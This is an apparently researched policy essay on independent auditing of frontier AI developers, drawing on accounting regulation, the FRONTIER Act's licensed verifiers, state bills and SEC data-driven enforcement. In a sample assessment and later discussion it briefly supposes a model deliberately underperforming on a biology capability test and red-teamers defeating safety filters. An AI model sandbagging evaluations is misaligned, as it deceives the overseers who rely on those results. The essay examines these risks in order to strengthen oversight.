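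KPMG did not report substantial doubt about Silicon Valley Bank. Under the PCAOB's rules, a company's failure within the year does not by itself show that the auditor did poor work, because auditors are not responsible for predicting events. Roughly half of US companies that go bankrupt had a going-concern warning in their last audit report, and most companies that get one survive the following year. A warning about a bank might also start the run that closes it.

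Insurance regulation comes closer to judging adequacy. An insurer keeps reserves for claims it has not yet paid, and state regulators require an actuary to give a yearly opinion on whether those reserves are reasonable. Suppose a car insurer has paid $60 million for accidents that happened in 2024. If insurers have usually paid 60% of the total by this stage, the actuary expects a total of $100 million and looks for reserves of about $40 million. If the share in past years ranged from 56% to 65%, anything from $32 million to $47 million might be reasonable. The actuary must also decide how large a shortfall would be material, state whether there is a significant risk of one that large, and explain the main causes of that risk. Life insurers' actuaries test whether the company's assets would still cover its promises if interest rates moved sharply, but no rule required a similar opinion on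 Silicon Valley Bank.

These opinions depend on long records of similar claims and are less reliable when the records are short. American insurers began selling long-term care policies, which pay for nursing homes and similar care, before they knew how long customers would need care. In January 2018, General Electric disclosed that it would have to add about $15 billion to its reserves for old policies. An AI assessor has even less evidence to use than those actuaries had.

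### The two checks in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives bill would require adequacy assessments anyway, but only for the largest developers. Those companies would need the compliance audit as well.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
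| Question | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards good enough? |
| Who does it | A competent third party | A licensed IVO |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time |

The assessment covers only developers that meet both size tests. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that a start-up could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything and so escape the assessment. He wants meeting either test to be enough.

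The bill defines good enough as "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough safeguards to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The assessment covers the models a company uses internally as well as those it sells.

Under Section 5, if an IVO delivered a report on June 1, the developer would have until June 15 to describe how it would respond to the recommendations. The IVO would then have a week to state whether that response was adequate. By July 1, the developer would have to send the government its own report, including the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the assessment. If the IVO later decided that a favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report that. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

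The first reports would take much longer. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the first suitable one got its license. Six more months could pass before a report was due, so the whole process might take about two years from enactment.

The bill also does not clearly require a developer to fix what the IVO finds. It would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or not filing a response. But the response only has to describe the steps the company "has taken or intends to take", so a company that intends to do very little could still comply. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill this gap, but it is unclear whom those rules would bind. If the IVO thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the Secretary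 of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. Fathom, a non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO approach, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before that point.

### Where the bill stands

H.R. 9925 has made little visible progress. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam was pushing in August for a September markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He also wanted to add language on containing models, after the July incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the July referral to two committees as the latest action.

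Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the July bill she led with Rep. Jay Obernolte, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. It still relies on IVOs but would not override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audit could continue alongside it. Sponsors of any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

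### Applying the test to claim (c)

The example developer earns about $1.5 billion in three years, so the July bill would require only a compliance audit. Suppose it hires an IVO anyway to examine claim (c), that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Take one danger, that someone uses the model to help make a biological weapon that kills a million people. Suppose also that the model's benefits are worth $2 billion a year. The bill does not explain how to weigh money against lives. Federal agencies often do so by putting a value on each death they prevent, which is close to $14 million at the Department of Transportation. A million deaths would then count as $14 trillion, and the model would pass if:

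> $2 billion > yearly probability × $14 trillion

The probability would therefore have to be below 1 in 7,000.

| Yearly chance of a million deaths | Expected harm per year | Do benefits of $2 billion outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $14 billion | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.4 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | $140 million | Yes |

To choose between these rows, the assessor would have to estimate how many people would try, how likely they are to get past the safeguards, how much the model would help them, and how often they would then succeed. Attempts to defeat the safeguards give some evidence of how likely people are to get past them, and the biology test gives a little evidence of how much the model would help. There is very little data on how many people would try or how often they would succeed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for instance, had money and trained scientists but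 failed when it attempted biological attacks in the 1990s, and it is hard to know how much a modern model would have changed that.

If the assessor's low and high estimates for each step differed by a factor of five, multiplying all the high estimates would give an answer 625 times larger than multiplying all the low ones. Independent errors would partly cancel out, so a fair range might be closer to 25-fold. That range could still run from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50,000, which includes the limit of 1 in 7,000.

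The benefits are uncertain too, and the bill doesn't specify what to compare them with. Customers might lose $2 billion if the model disappeared without a replacement, but much less if they could go back to the version released nine days earlier. The extra risk of the newer version might also be small. An assessor could change the result from fail to pass by choosing a different comparison, without learning anything new about the model.

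Even so, an honest assessment could be useful if it explained its reasoning, as an actuary's opinion does. One for the example developer might read:

> We think the safeguards against biological misuse probably meet the test, but our confidence is low. We estimate that the yearly chance of a million deaths is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 50,000. The limit is 1 in 7,000 if the developer's estimate of benefits is right, but we could not confirm that estimate. The released model scored 41% on the biology test, and our testers needed 30 hours to defeat its filters. We could not rule out that the model deliberately underperformed on the biology test. One member of our team believes the safeguards fail the test. We would change our conclusion if a later version scored above 60% on the biology test or if someone defeated the filters in under ten hours. We recommend identity checks for users who ask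 for detailed help with dangerous viruses.

Readers who doubted the figure for benefits could substitute their own and see whether the answer changed. The bill would require the IVO to describe its methods and anything that limited its work, but not to state how confident it was. The Under Secretary could add that requirement by rule. The bill also lets the Under Secretary use extra assessments to reproduce earlier findings. If two IVOs reached opposite conclusions from the same evidence, the government would learn how much weight either report deserved.

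An assessor would also need records staff made at the time of each decision, because explanations written months later tend to leave out the doubts. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late without such records and truly independent verification. Section 5 requires developers and IVOs to keep the reports and supporting materials for five years, but it does not require developers to record safety decisions as they make them.

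### The case for competing private verifiers

The idea behind IVOs comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in April 2023. Under their plan, a government decides what result it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Companies must hire one of these regulators, which compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government can revoke the license of any regulator that doesn't achieve the result.

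King argues that this suits a technology whose tests go out of date quickly, because Congress would not have to put today's tests into law. Private verifiers could also attract engineers from AI companies and experts from the insurance industry. Fathom makes a similar argument and wants the verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". OpenAI supports the approach, and in September it backed parts of the July bill, including mandatory outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. AVERI, the institute that studies AI audits, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" but wanted some changes, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

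The weak point of licensing IVOs is that the government would get little feedback on which ones were careless. If it licensed regulators for self-driving cars, it could count crashes and soon see whose clients had too many, but AI catastrophes are too rare to judge IVOs this way. Suppose a careless IVO had five clients for ten years, each with a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year. There would still be a 60% chance that none of them had one, and the IVO would look as good as a careful competitor. Meanwhile, developers might prefer an IVO that was easy to satisfy. Commerce would have to judge IVOs on smaller failures, such as weaknesses they missed and other people found. This could work, but it would require more expert government staff than the idea of a market suggests.

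### Who should weigh benefits against deaths

Some critics object less to private testing than to letting a private body decide how much risk the public should bear. The bill's test allows a model to be more dangerous if it is more valuable. A model with benefits worth $200 billion a year would pass the calculation above even if it had a 1% yearly chance of killing a million people. Many voters would probably reject that tradeoff, but they cannot remove an IVO's lead partner.

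In Europe, private companies already make this kind of decision about medical devices. National governments authorize them to check whether the benefits of riskier devices outweigh their dangers, while in the United States the Food and Drug Administration does this itself. One of the European companies, TÜV Rheinland, certified the French manufacturer PIP for years without noticing that it was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

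Others would have government staff do the assessing too. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release, according to Hashim and colleagues. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff, would require government approval before release but have IVOs do the testing. Government evaluators don't depend on a developer for fees, and they can more easily use classified information about weapons. But most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, and the government would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

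Public assessors can fail as well. Government examiners were responsible for judging whether Silicon Valley Bank was sound, yet when it collapsed it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that examiners had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. Private reports also need officials to act on them. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, who warned that an earlier draft of the federal bill would be "just words on paper" without federal enforcement staff.

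Separating the estimate from the decision would answer much of the critics' objection. Nuclear regulation works roughly this way. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a goal that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbor's risk of dying in an accident. Engineers, many of them employed by the plants, estimate the chances of different failures, and the commission decides what to do about the results. An IVO could likewise report a range of probabilities for an AI model, while a public official set the limit and explained why. The estimates would be much weaker than those for reactors, because reactor engineers can draw on decades of records of failed pumps and valves.

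### The case for stopping at compliance

The remaining option is to require only compliance audits, as Illinois does. These are cheaper, and two auditors should agree on whether staff followed a clear rule. But two assessors might well disagree about claim (c), and a favorable opinion on it might reassure the public more than the evidence justifies. King, who supports both checks, compares a compliance audit to seeing whether a student answered the essay question, and an assessment of claim (c) to judging the student's argument.

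Assessing adequacy also requires a company to reveal more. NetChoice, which also opposed the Illinois audit, complained that the "aggressive auditing regime" in the earlier federal draft could put trade secrets at risk, the Washington Examiner reported.

These are good reasons not to call an adequacy assessment an audit or promise the same level of assurance, but they are weaker reasons to skip the assessment altogether. If nobody outside the company judges the framework, a developer can weaken it and keep getting clean reports. A legislature could prevent this by setting the danger threshold itself, but it would face the same uncertainty as an IVO and find it harder to change the threshold when the test went out of date.

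## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditors

The example developer might pay $1 million a year for the kind of audit that *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends for leading developers. The developer would choose the auditor and decide whether to rehire it. An auditor who reported three skipped reviews as a serious failure could lose the client to one who called them a paperwork problem. Audits of company accounts have the same conflict of interest, and most rules on auditor independence try to weaken it without changing who pays.

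### What Enron paid Andersen

In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. This was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose the client. But Enron was the Houston office's largest client, and the partner in charge had far more at stake than the firm as a whole. When senior partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, they noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep it. A month later, after Enron complained about an Andersen accounting expert who had objected to some of its methods, the firm stopped him from advising on the account.

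The Sarbanes-Oxley Act responded with four main rules:

- At listed companies, a committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor. The finance chief, who is responsible for the figures, no longer makes the choice.
- Auditors may not sell their audit clients services such as bookkeeping, valuing assets or running internal audit, because they would then be checking their own work. Tax advice is still allowed if the committee approves it.
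- The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must step down after five years. SEC rules then keep them off that client's audit for another five.
- A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen.

The firm itself can stay indefinitely. Deloitte and its predecessors have audited Procter & Gamble since 1890. In 2011 the PCAOB suggested making companies change firms periodically, but the House voted 321 to 62 to forbid this, and the board dropped the idea. The European Union generally requires a change after ten years, with some extensions.

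Research on consulting fees gives the ban only partial support. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought more consulting and other non-audit services from their auditors. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no sign that the fees made auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail.

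Companies can also threaten to replace an auditor who disagrees with them. A US public company that changes auditors must therefore announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements. The former auditor must then state publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. This rule would be easy to copy for AI audits.

### How the PCAOB supervises audit firms

A firm must register with the PCAOB before it audits a US public company. The PCAOB inspects the firm every year if it has more than 100 such clients, and at least once every three years otherwise. Inspectors choose some of the firm's audits, mainly riskier ones, and examine the hardest parts of each.

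The inspection report describes the deficient audits without naming the clients. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of the firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within twelve months. It can also fine firms, bar individuals from auditing public companies and revoke a firm's registration. Its largest fine so far, $25 million in 2024, was against KPMG's Dutch firm, where hundreds of staff had cheated on internal training exams. Most of the board's budget comes from a compulsory fee on public companies, so audit firms can't threaten to withhold its funding.

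Inspections work best when the firm does not know which files the inspectors will open. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG's US firm obtained confidential lists of planned inspections through people it had hired from the PCAOB, and staff improved some of the files before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 over this and a separate exam-cheating scandal.

There is some evidence that the threat of inspection improves audits. For years, some countries refused to let PCAOB inspectors visit local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared these firms with foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported more material weaknesses.

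### What a deficiency rate means

| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected audits with a serious deficiency | 29% | 34% | 40% | 46% | 39% |

The four largest US firms did better than average, with a rate of 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024.

A deficiency in this sense means that the auditor signed its opinion without having gathered enough evidence to support it. In the example of the developer's $300,000 of revenue, the audit would be deficient if nobody had checked when the customer's access began, even if the figure was right. The 39% rate therefore does not mean that 39% of accounts were wrong, or that 39% of all audits were deficient, because inspectors mostly pick audits they expect to be difficult and the mix of firms changes from year to year. An audit in which inspectors found no deficiency may still be poor, since they read only parts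 of the file.

Even so, the rates are high for a profession with detailed standards and a century of practice. A new body inspecting AI audits should expect worse results at first and explain this to the public in advance.

### BF Borgers

In May 2024 the SEC shut down the public-company practice of BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm whose clients included Donald Trump's media company. The SEC found that the firm had deliberately failed to follow PCAOB standards in work used in more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. Staff copied documents from earlier audits, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never happened. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and accepted permanent bans from auditing public companies. Hundreds of clients had to find new auditors at short notice.

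BF Borgers was registered with the PCAOB, and inspectors had already found serious deficiencies in its audits, but it kept signing opinions until the SEC acted. Inspection helps only if somebody follows up quickly on bad results. The hiring rules also did little to help, because an independent committee can still choose a firm for its low fees.

### The attempt to abolish the PCAOB

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have moved the PCAOB's work into the SEC. Supporters thought the two bodies duplicated each other. Opponents feared losing experienced inspectors and the agreements that let them work abroad. The following month, the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and the Senate removed it.

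The PCAOB remains a separate body, but the SEC has changed its leadership and cut its budget. PCAOB chair Erica Williams resigned in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman. By early 2026 the SEC had filled four of the board's five seats with new members. It also approved a 2026 budget of $362 million for the board, about 9% less than the year before.

The SEC could make these changes easily because a 2010 Supreme Court decision let it remove board members without showing misconduct. It had already replaced the whole board in 2017 and removed another chair in 2021. Anyone designing a similar body for AI should expect each new administration to try to change its leadership, even if the body has a guaranteed source of income.

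### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept choosing and paying its own auditors. For the other, the researchers changed several things at once:

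1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate that covered the cost of proper work.
3. They sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements without warning the auditors.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors invented them. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state.

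This is unusually strong evidence, because the two groups differed only by chance before the experiment. But it doesn't show which change mattered most, and assigning auditors at random might have achieved much less on its own. Repeat measurements could be used to check the auditors' reports because a chimney's emissions have a true value. If a second assessor disagreed about whether an AI developer's remaining risk was "acceptable", that would not prove the first was dishonest.

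The method would work much better for claim (b), that all 40 releases passed the required review. Suppose an auditor examined 25 of the files and approved them all, although three had been signed without a real review. An overseer who re-examined five of the 25 at random would have about a 50% chance of finding at least one of the three. This would take a fifth of the original work, and an auditor who faced that chance of being caught every year would have good reason to be careful.

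### Independence rules in the AI laws

The Illinois General Assembly adopted two rules on independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's results. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has the same two rules for its compliance audit. Its licensing system covers only IVOs, not these auditors.

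| | Public company audit | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor? | Independent directors | Developer | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Selling other services to the client | Mostly banned | No specific rule | No specific rule | Left to Commerce Department rules |
| Rotation | Partners after five years | None | None | Left to Commerce Department rules |
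| Cooling-off period | One year for senior finance jobs | None | None | Left to Commerce Department rules |
| Who supervises the auditor? | PCAOB, under the SEC | Nobody | Nobody | Under Secretary of Commerce |

The ban on result-based pay would stop the example developer from offering a $200,000 bonus for a clean report, but the developer could still hire another auditor next year, which could cost the current one $1 million. "Financial interest" is also unclear. It clearly covers an audit firm that owns shares in the developer, but may not cover one that earns $3 million a year from helping the developer design its safety tests. Both texts require the report to list conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit, such as shares an employee holds from a previous job at the developer, but neither requires anyone to remove those conflicts.

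The Illinois Act also provides no register or inspections of auditors and no penalties for careless ones. The state can act against the developer, and an auditor who is an accountant could lose a professional license, but the Act doesn't require auditors to be accountants. A firm like BF Borgers could therefore copy one developer's audit report for another without breaking any specific rule in the Act.

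California has gone a little further. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that creates a state framework for IVOs and another that sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Registration was also the easy part of the PCAOB's job. A register identifies the auditors to inspect, but someone still has to review their audit files.

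### How the federal bill would license IVOs

To get a license, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would also have to submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would recommend and check corrections, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate before granting the license. Commerce would write the detailed conflict-of-interest rules, which must require IVOs to report their funding sources and to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders.

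The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if, for example, the plan was misleading, the IVO seriously failed to follow it, the IVO lost its independence or new technology made its methods obsolete. Expert panels could advise on licensing and revocation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report each year on how many IVOs existed, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were.

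These rules are much stronger than those in Illinois, and stronger in one respect than the accounting rules, since the PCAOB does not approve a firm's methods in advance. But the fines in the bill's section on IVOs apply only to developers. The PCAOB can fine a firm $100,000 for a moderate failure, whereas the Under Secretary might have to choose between revoking an IVO's license and doing very little. Commerce's rules could add intermediate steps, such as closer supervision or a limit on new clients.

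The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Injured people and the families of those who died could sue only for willful misconduct, not carelessness, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Financial auditors have no such protection, and the prospect of paying investors gives them another reason to work carefully. The argument for immunity is reasonable, because one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt any IVO, and few organizations would enter the market facing that risk. A better compromise might let victims sue a careless IVO for up to a fixed amount, perhaps ten times its yearly fee, so that it could buy insurance.

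The developer would still choose and pay its IVO. But if Commerce ordered some of its extra assessments at random and without warning, they would be similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

### An overseer for private auditors, or public ones

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, but the body would otherwise be free to update its methods to keep pace with AI companies' models. It could discipline auditors and withdraw their accreditation. The paper argues that developers now negotiate each assessment privately and heavily influence its scope, timing and publication, so readers can't easily tell a demanding audit from a lenient one. An overseer with access to the audit files could make that distinction.

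The proposal also calls for standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and a search for ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. It recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors, whereas the one-year rule in accounting covers only moves from the auditor to the client. Staff of METR and Apollo Research, which might do some of these audits, are among the authors, so it is to their credit that they ask for an overseer with power over their own employers.

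Others want the government to do part of the auditing itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi, Kriecherbauer and colleagues studied auditing in nine industries, including nuclear power and life sciences. They recommend that public bodies carry out the most safety-critical tests of advanced models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings, because the risks are large, the information is sensitive and checking developers' claims is expensive. Under public supervision, private auditors could test security, governance and a model's outward behavior. The researchers estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees to do this work.

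At the example developer, a private firm would match the 40 releases to their reviews, while a government team would train a copy of the model to see whether it had deliberately underperformed on the biology test. This division makes sense because the government team's job requires access to the developer's most valuable secret. Staffing that team would be difficult, since AI companies can pay people with the necessary skills several times a government salary. Private firms would still do much of the work, so an overseer would still be necessary.

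### The White House commitments

The first company-wide audits may begin before any of these bodies exist. In December 2026 the White House published deadlines for the six companies that had signed its September accord. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance, Stan reports.

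In company accounting, the independent committee is in place first because it hires the auditor. Under these deadlines, the companies may hire auditors a month before their committees meet, which probably leaves the choice to the executives whose work the auditors will examine. The companies could avoid this by letting the committee approve the appointment. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and it sets no date by which the auditors must finish.

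Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the dates. He knows how auditor supervision works from his time as chairman of the SEC, which replaced the PCAOB's whole board in 2017 under him.

### Evaluators whom the state assigns

The ASSURE Act (AB 1), a bill introduced in California on December 7, would take the choice of auditor away from large frontier developers by placing "state-assigned embedded evaluators" inside them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes these developers as companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This threshold would cover a start-up with large research costs and no revenue, which SB 53's $500 million revenue test excludes. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety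 auditors in major AI companies*, reports that the bill would also extend the state's rules to model development, requiring developers to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and allowing the state to issue emergency orders.

State assignment of evaluators is the part of the bill that most resembles the Gujarat experiment. An evaluator who can't lose the job by annoying the developer has less reason to be lenient. But the evaluator's strictness would still depend a lot on who set the fee and whether anyone repeated some of the work.

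Embedding evaluators in the company helps with speed, since they could see each of the example developer's 40 releases before it went out. But evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff for years may come to see problems as the company does. The US agency that supervises national banks has the same difficulty with examiners who work full-time on one large bank, and it generally moves the lead examiner after five years. At an AI developer, two or three years might be a better limit.

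### A market with very few clients

Most of these rules assume that there are plenty of auditors and clients, which is not yet true of frontier AI. International ethics rules for accountants treat a listed client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 15% of a firm's total fees for two years in a row. If this continues for five years, the firm must normally stop auditing that client. An AI audit firm with no other business would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay under the limit. A market of ten large developers could support only one such firm.

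A firm could stay under 15% by doing other work, such as security testing for banks, as long as it didn't sell that work to the developers it audited. Large accounting firms would meet the limit easily but would have to hire or subcontract AI experts. The federal bill allows IVOs to subcontract and applies the same conflict rules to the subcontractors. Philanthropy is another source of income. METR has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. Even an evaluator that takes no fee could lose access for its next evaluation after publishing a harsh report, unless the law guarantees that access.

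Qualified people are scarce, and many have worked for the companies they would audit. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI, as did AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI safety institute, later joined Anthropic. These moves give auditors knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere, and a strict two-year ban on moving in either direction might leave too few people to do the work. Demand may also grow quickly, since Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. A sensible first step would be to require auditors to sell any shares in AI developers and to stay off audits of a former employer for two years. They could audit its competitors in the meantime, though the former employer would need to trust them to keep its secrets.

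With ten audits a year, an overseer could recheck part of every one, which the PCAOB could never do for thousands of companies. Discipline would be harder, because revoking the license of one of three IVOs might leave several developers without an assessor. Prosecutors had a similar problem with KPMG. Andersen's collapse had already reduced the largest accounting firms from five to four, and convicting KPMG might have left only three. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters, and the Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution in return for $456 million and outside monitoring.

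## Publishing disclosures in machine-readable form

An auditor checks one company at a time, but some kinds of misreporting show up only when somebody compares thousands of companies. The SEC can make these comparisons with little manual work because US public companies must label the figures in their accounts so that software can read them.

### How a company tags a figure

Companies use eXtensible Business Reporting Language (XBRL), a free standard for labeling business data. It depends on a shared dictionary of terms, called a taxonomy. The FASB maintains the US GAAP taxonomy, which has well over 10,000 terms, and updates it every year.

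Suppose again that the example developer has 40 contracts like the October one, so on December 31 it owes customers $36 million of future access. Its balance sheet gives amounts in millions, so a reader sees "36.0". Behind that number, the file contains:

```
<ix:nonFraction name="us-gaap:ContractWithCustomerLiabilityCurrent"
  contextRef="dec31" unitRef="usd" scale="6" decimals="-5">36.0</ix:nonFraction>
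```

| Part | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | ContractWithCustomerLiabilityCurrent | Services that customers have paid for and the company still owes them, due within a year |
| Entity and period | "dec31" | Points to a block elsewhere in the file with the company's SEC number and the date, December 31, 2026 |
| Unit | "usd" | US dollars |
| Scale | 6 | Multiply the printed number by a million |
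| Precision | −5 | Accurate to the nearest $100,000 |

One company may call this line "deferred revenue" and another "customer prepayments". An analyst who searches for the tag finds both.

When the SEC began requiring XBRL in 2009, companies filed a normal document and a separate tagged copy, and the two could differ. Inline XBRL, which the SEC phased in from 2019 to 2021, puts the tags inside the document that people read. According to the SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress* (2026), 43 of the 55 types of filing it reviewed now require some machine-readable data.

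The SEC's filing system checks the tags on arrival. A serious technical error can stop a filing, while a lesser one produces a warning. Companies can also run free checks beforehand, such as one that looks for negative numbers where a number shouldn't be negative. But if the example developer had wrongly booked all 40 contracts as revenue, it would have tagged a liability of zero, and the file could have passed every check.

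Tagging is fairly cheap. In a 2018 survey of 1,032 smaller companies, the median cost of outsourcing it was $2,500 a year, though a survey of 139 mostly Nasdaq-listed companies found a cost of $7,500 per quarterly report. SEC staff estimate that each filing takes 53 hours of a company's own time. XBRL US, which promotes the standard, surveyed 26 companies and put the figure at about 22 hours.

### What the SEC does with the data

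In 2012 the SEC described an early risk-scoring tool, the Accounting Quality Model. It estimated how much of a company's profit came from accounting judgments rather than cash, and compared the result with those of similar companies. A later tool, Corporate Issuer Risk Assessment, looks for unusual patterns in tagged accounts that may deserve an investigation (Fleming, *Improving Disclosure with Smart Data*, 2016). The SEC's enforcement director called this tool the newest development in early detection (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2016). Current tools include Filer Profile, which highlights potentially high-risk figures, and iView, which can find tags that a company invented.

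The best-known cases concern earnings per share. Suppose a company with 100 million shares makes a profit of $20.4 million, or 20.4 cents a share, which it reports as 20 cents. Another $100,000 would bring it to 20.5 cents, which it could report as 21. If managers often find the extra $100,000, the digit 4 will rarely appear in the tenths place of unrounded earnings per share in cents.

*Quadrophobia* (Grundfest and Malenko, 2009) examined almost half a million quarterly earnings-per-share figures. The tenths-of-a-cent digit was a 4 about 8.5% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Companies that avoided 4s were also more likely to restate their accounts later. CFO Dive, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the SEC's earnings-per-share initiative was based on the same digit.

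| Company | Date of SEC case | Company's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | September 28, 2020 | $5 million |
| Fulton Financial | September 28, 2020 | $1.5 million |
| Healthcare Services Group | August 24, 2021 | $6 million |
| Rollins | April 18, 2022 | $8 million |
| Surgalign | August 2022 | $2 million |
| Gentex | February 7, 2023 | $4 million |

The SEC (2020) found that Interface, a carpet maker, often adjusted its accounts by hand when internal forecasts fell short of analysts' expectations. In a second case that day, it found that Fulton, a bank, reversed an allowance, which added a penny a share in a quarter when the bank would otherwise have missed the forecast. Healthcare Services Group delayed recording the cost of legal settlements, according to the SEC (2021). The SEC's *Atlanta-Based Pest Control Company, Former CFO Charged with Improper Earnings Management* (2022) describes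 how Rollins reduced its reserves by enough to round earnings per share up to the next penny. Nicodemus (2022) reports that four executives at Surgalign, which made medical implants, also had to return nearly $600,000 in bonuses.

These adjustments can be very small. According to the SEC's order, the chief accounting officer of Gentex, a maker of car mirrors, set aside $300,000 for executive bonuses, realized that this would make the company miss the forecast, and cut the amount by $200,000 the next day. Gentex had almost 300 million shares, so the change was worth less than a tenth of a cent per share. An auditor who judged materiality only by size would have ignored it. The SEC (2023) also found similar undocumented adjustments in other quarters.

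The SEC has since used tagged data in other investigations. One led to charges in October 2024 against Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast for playing down how the SolarWinds hackers had affected them. The four paid about $7 million in total.

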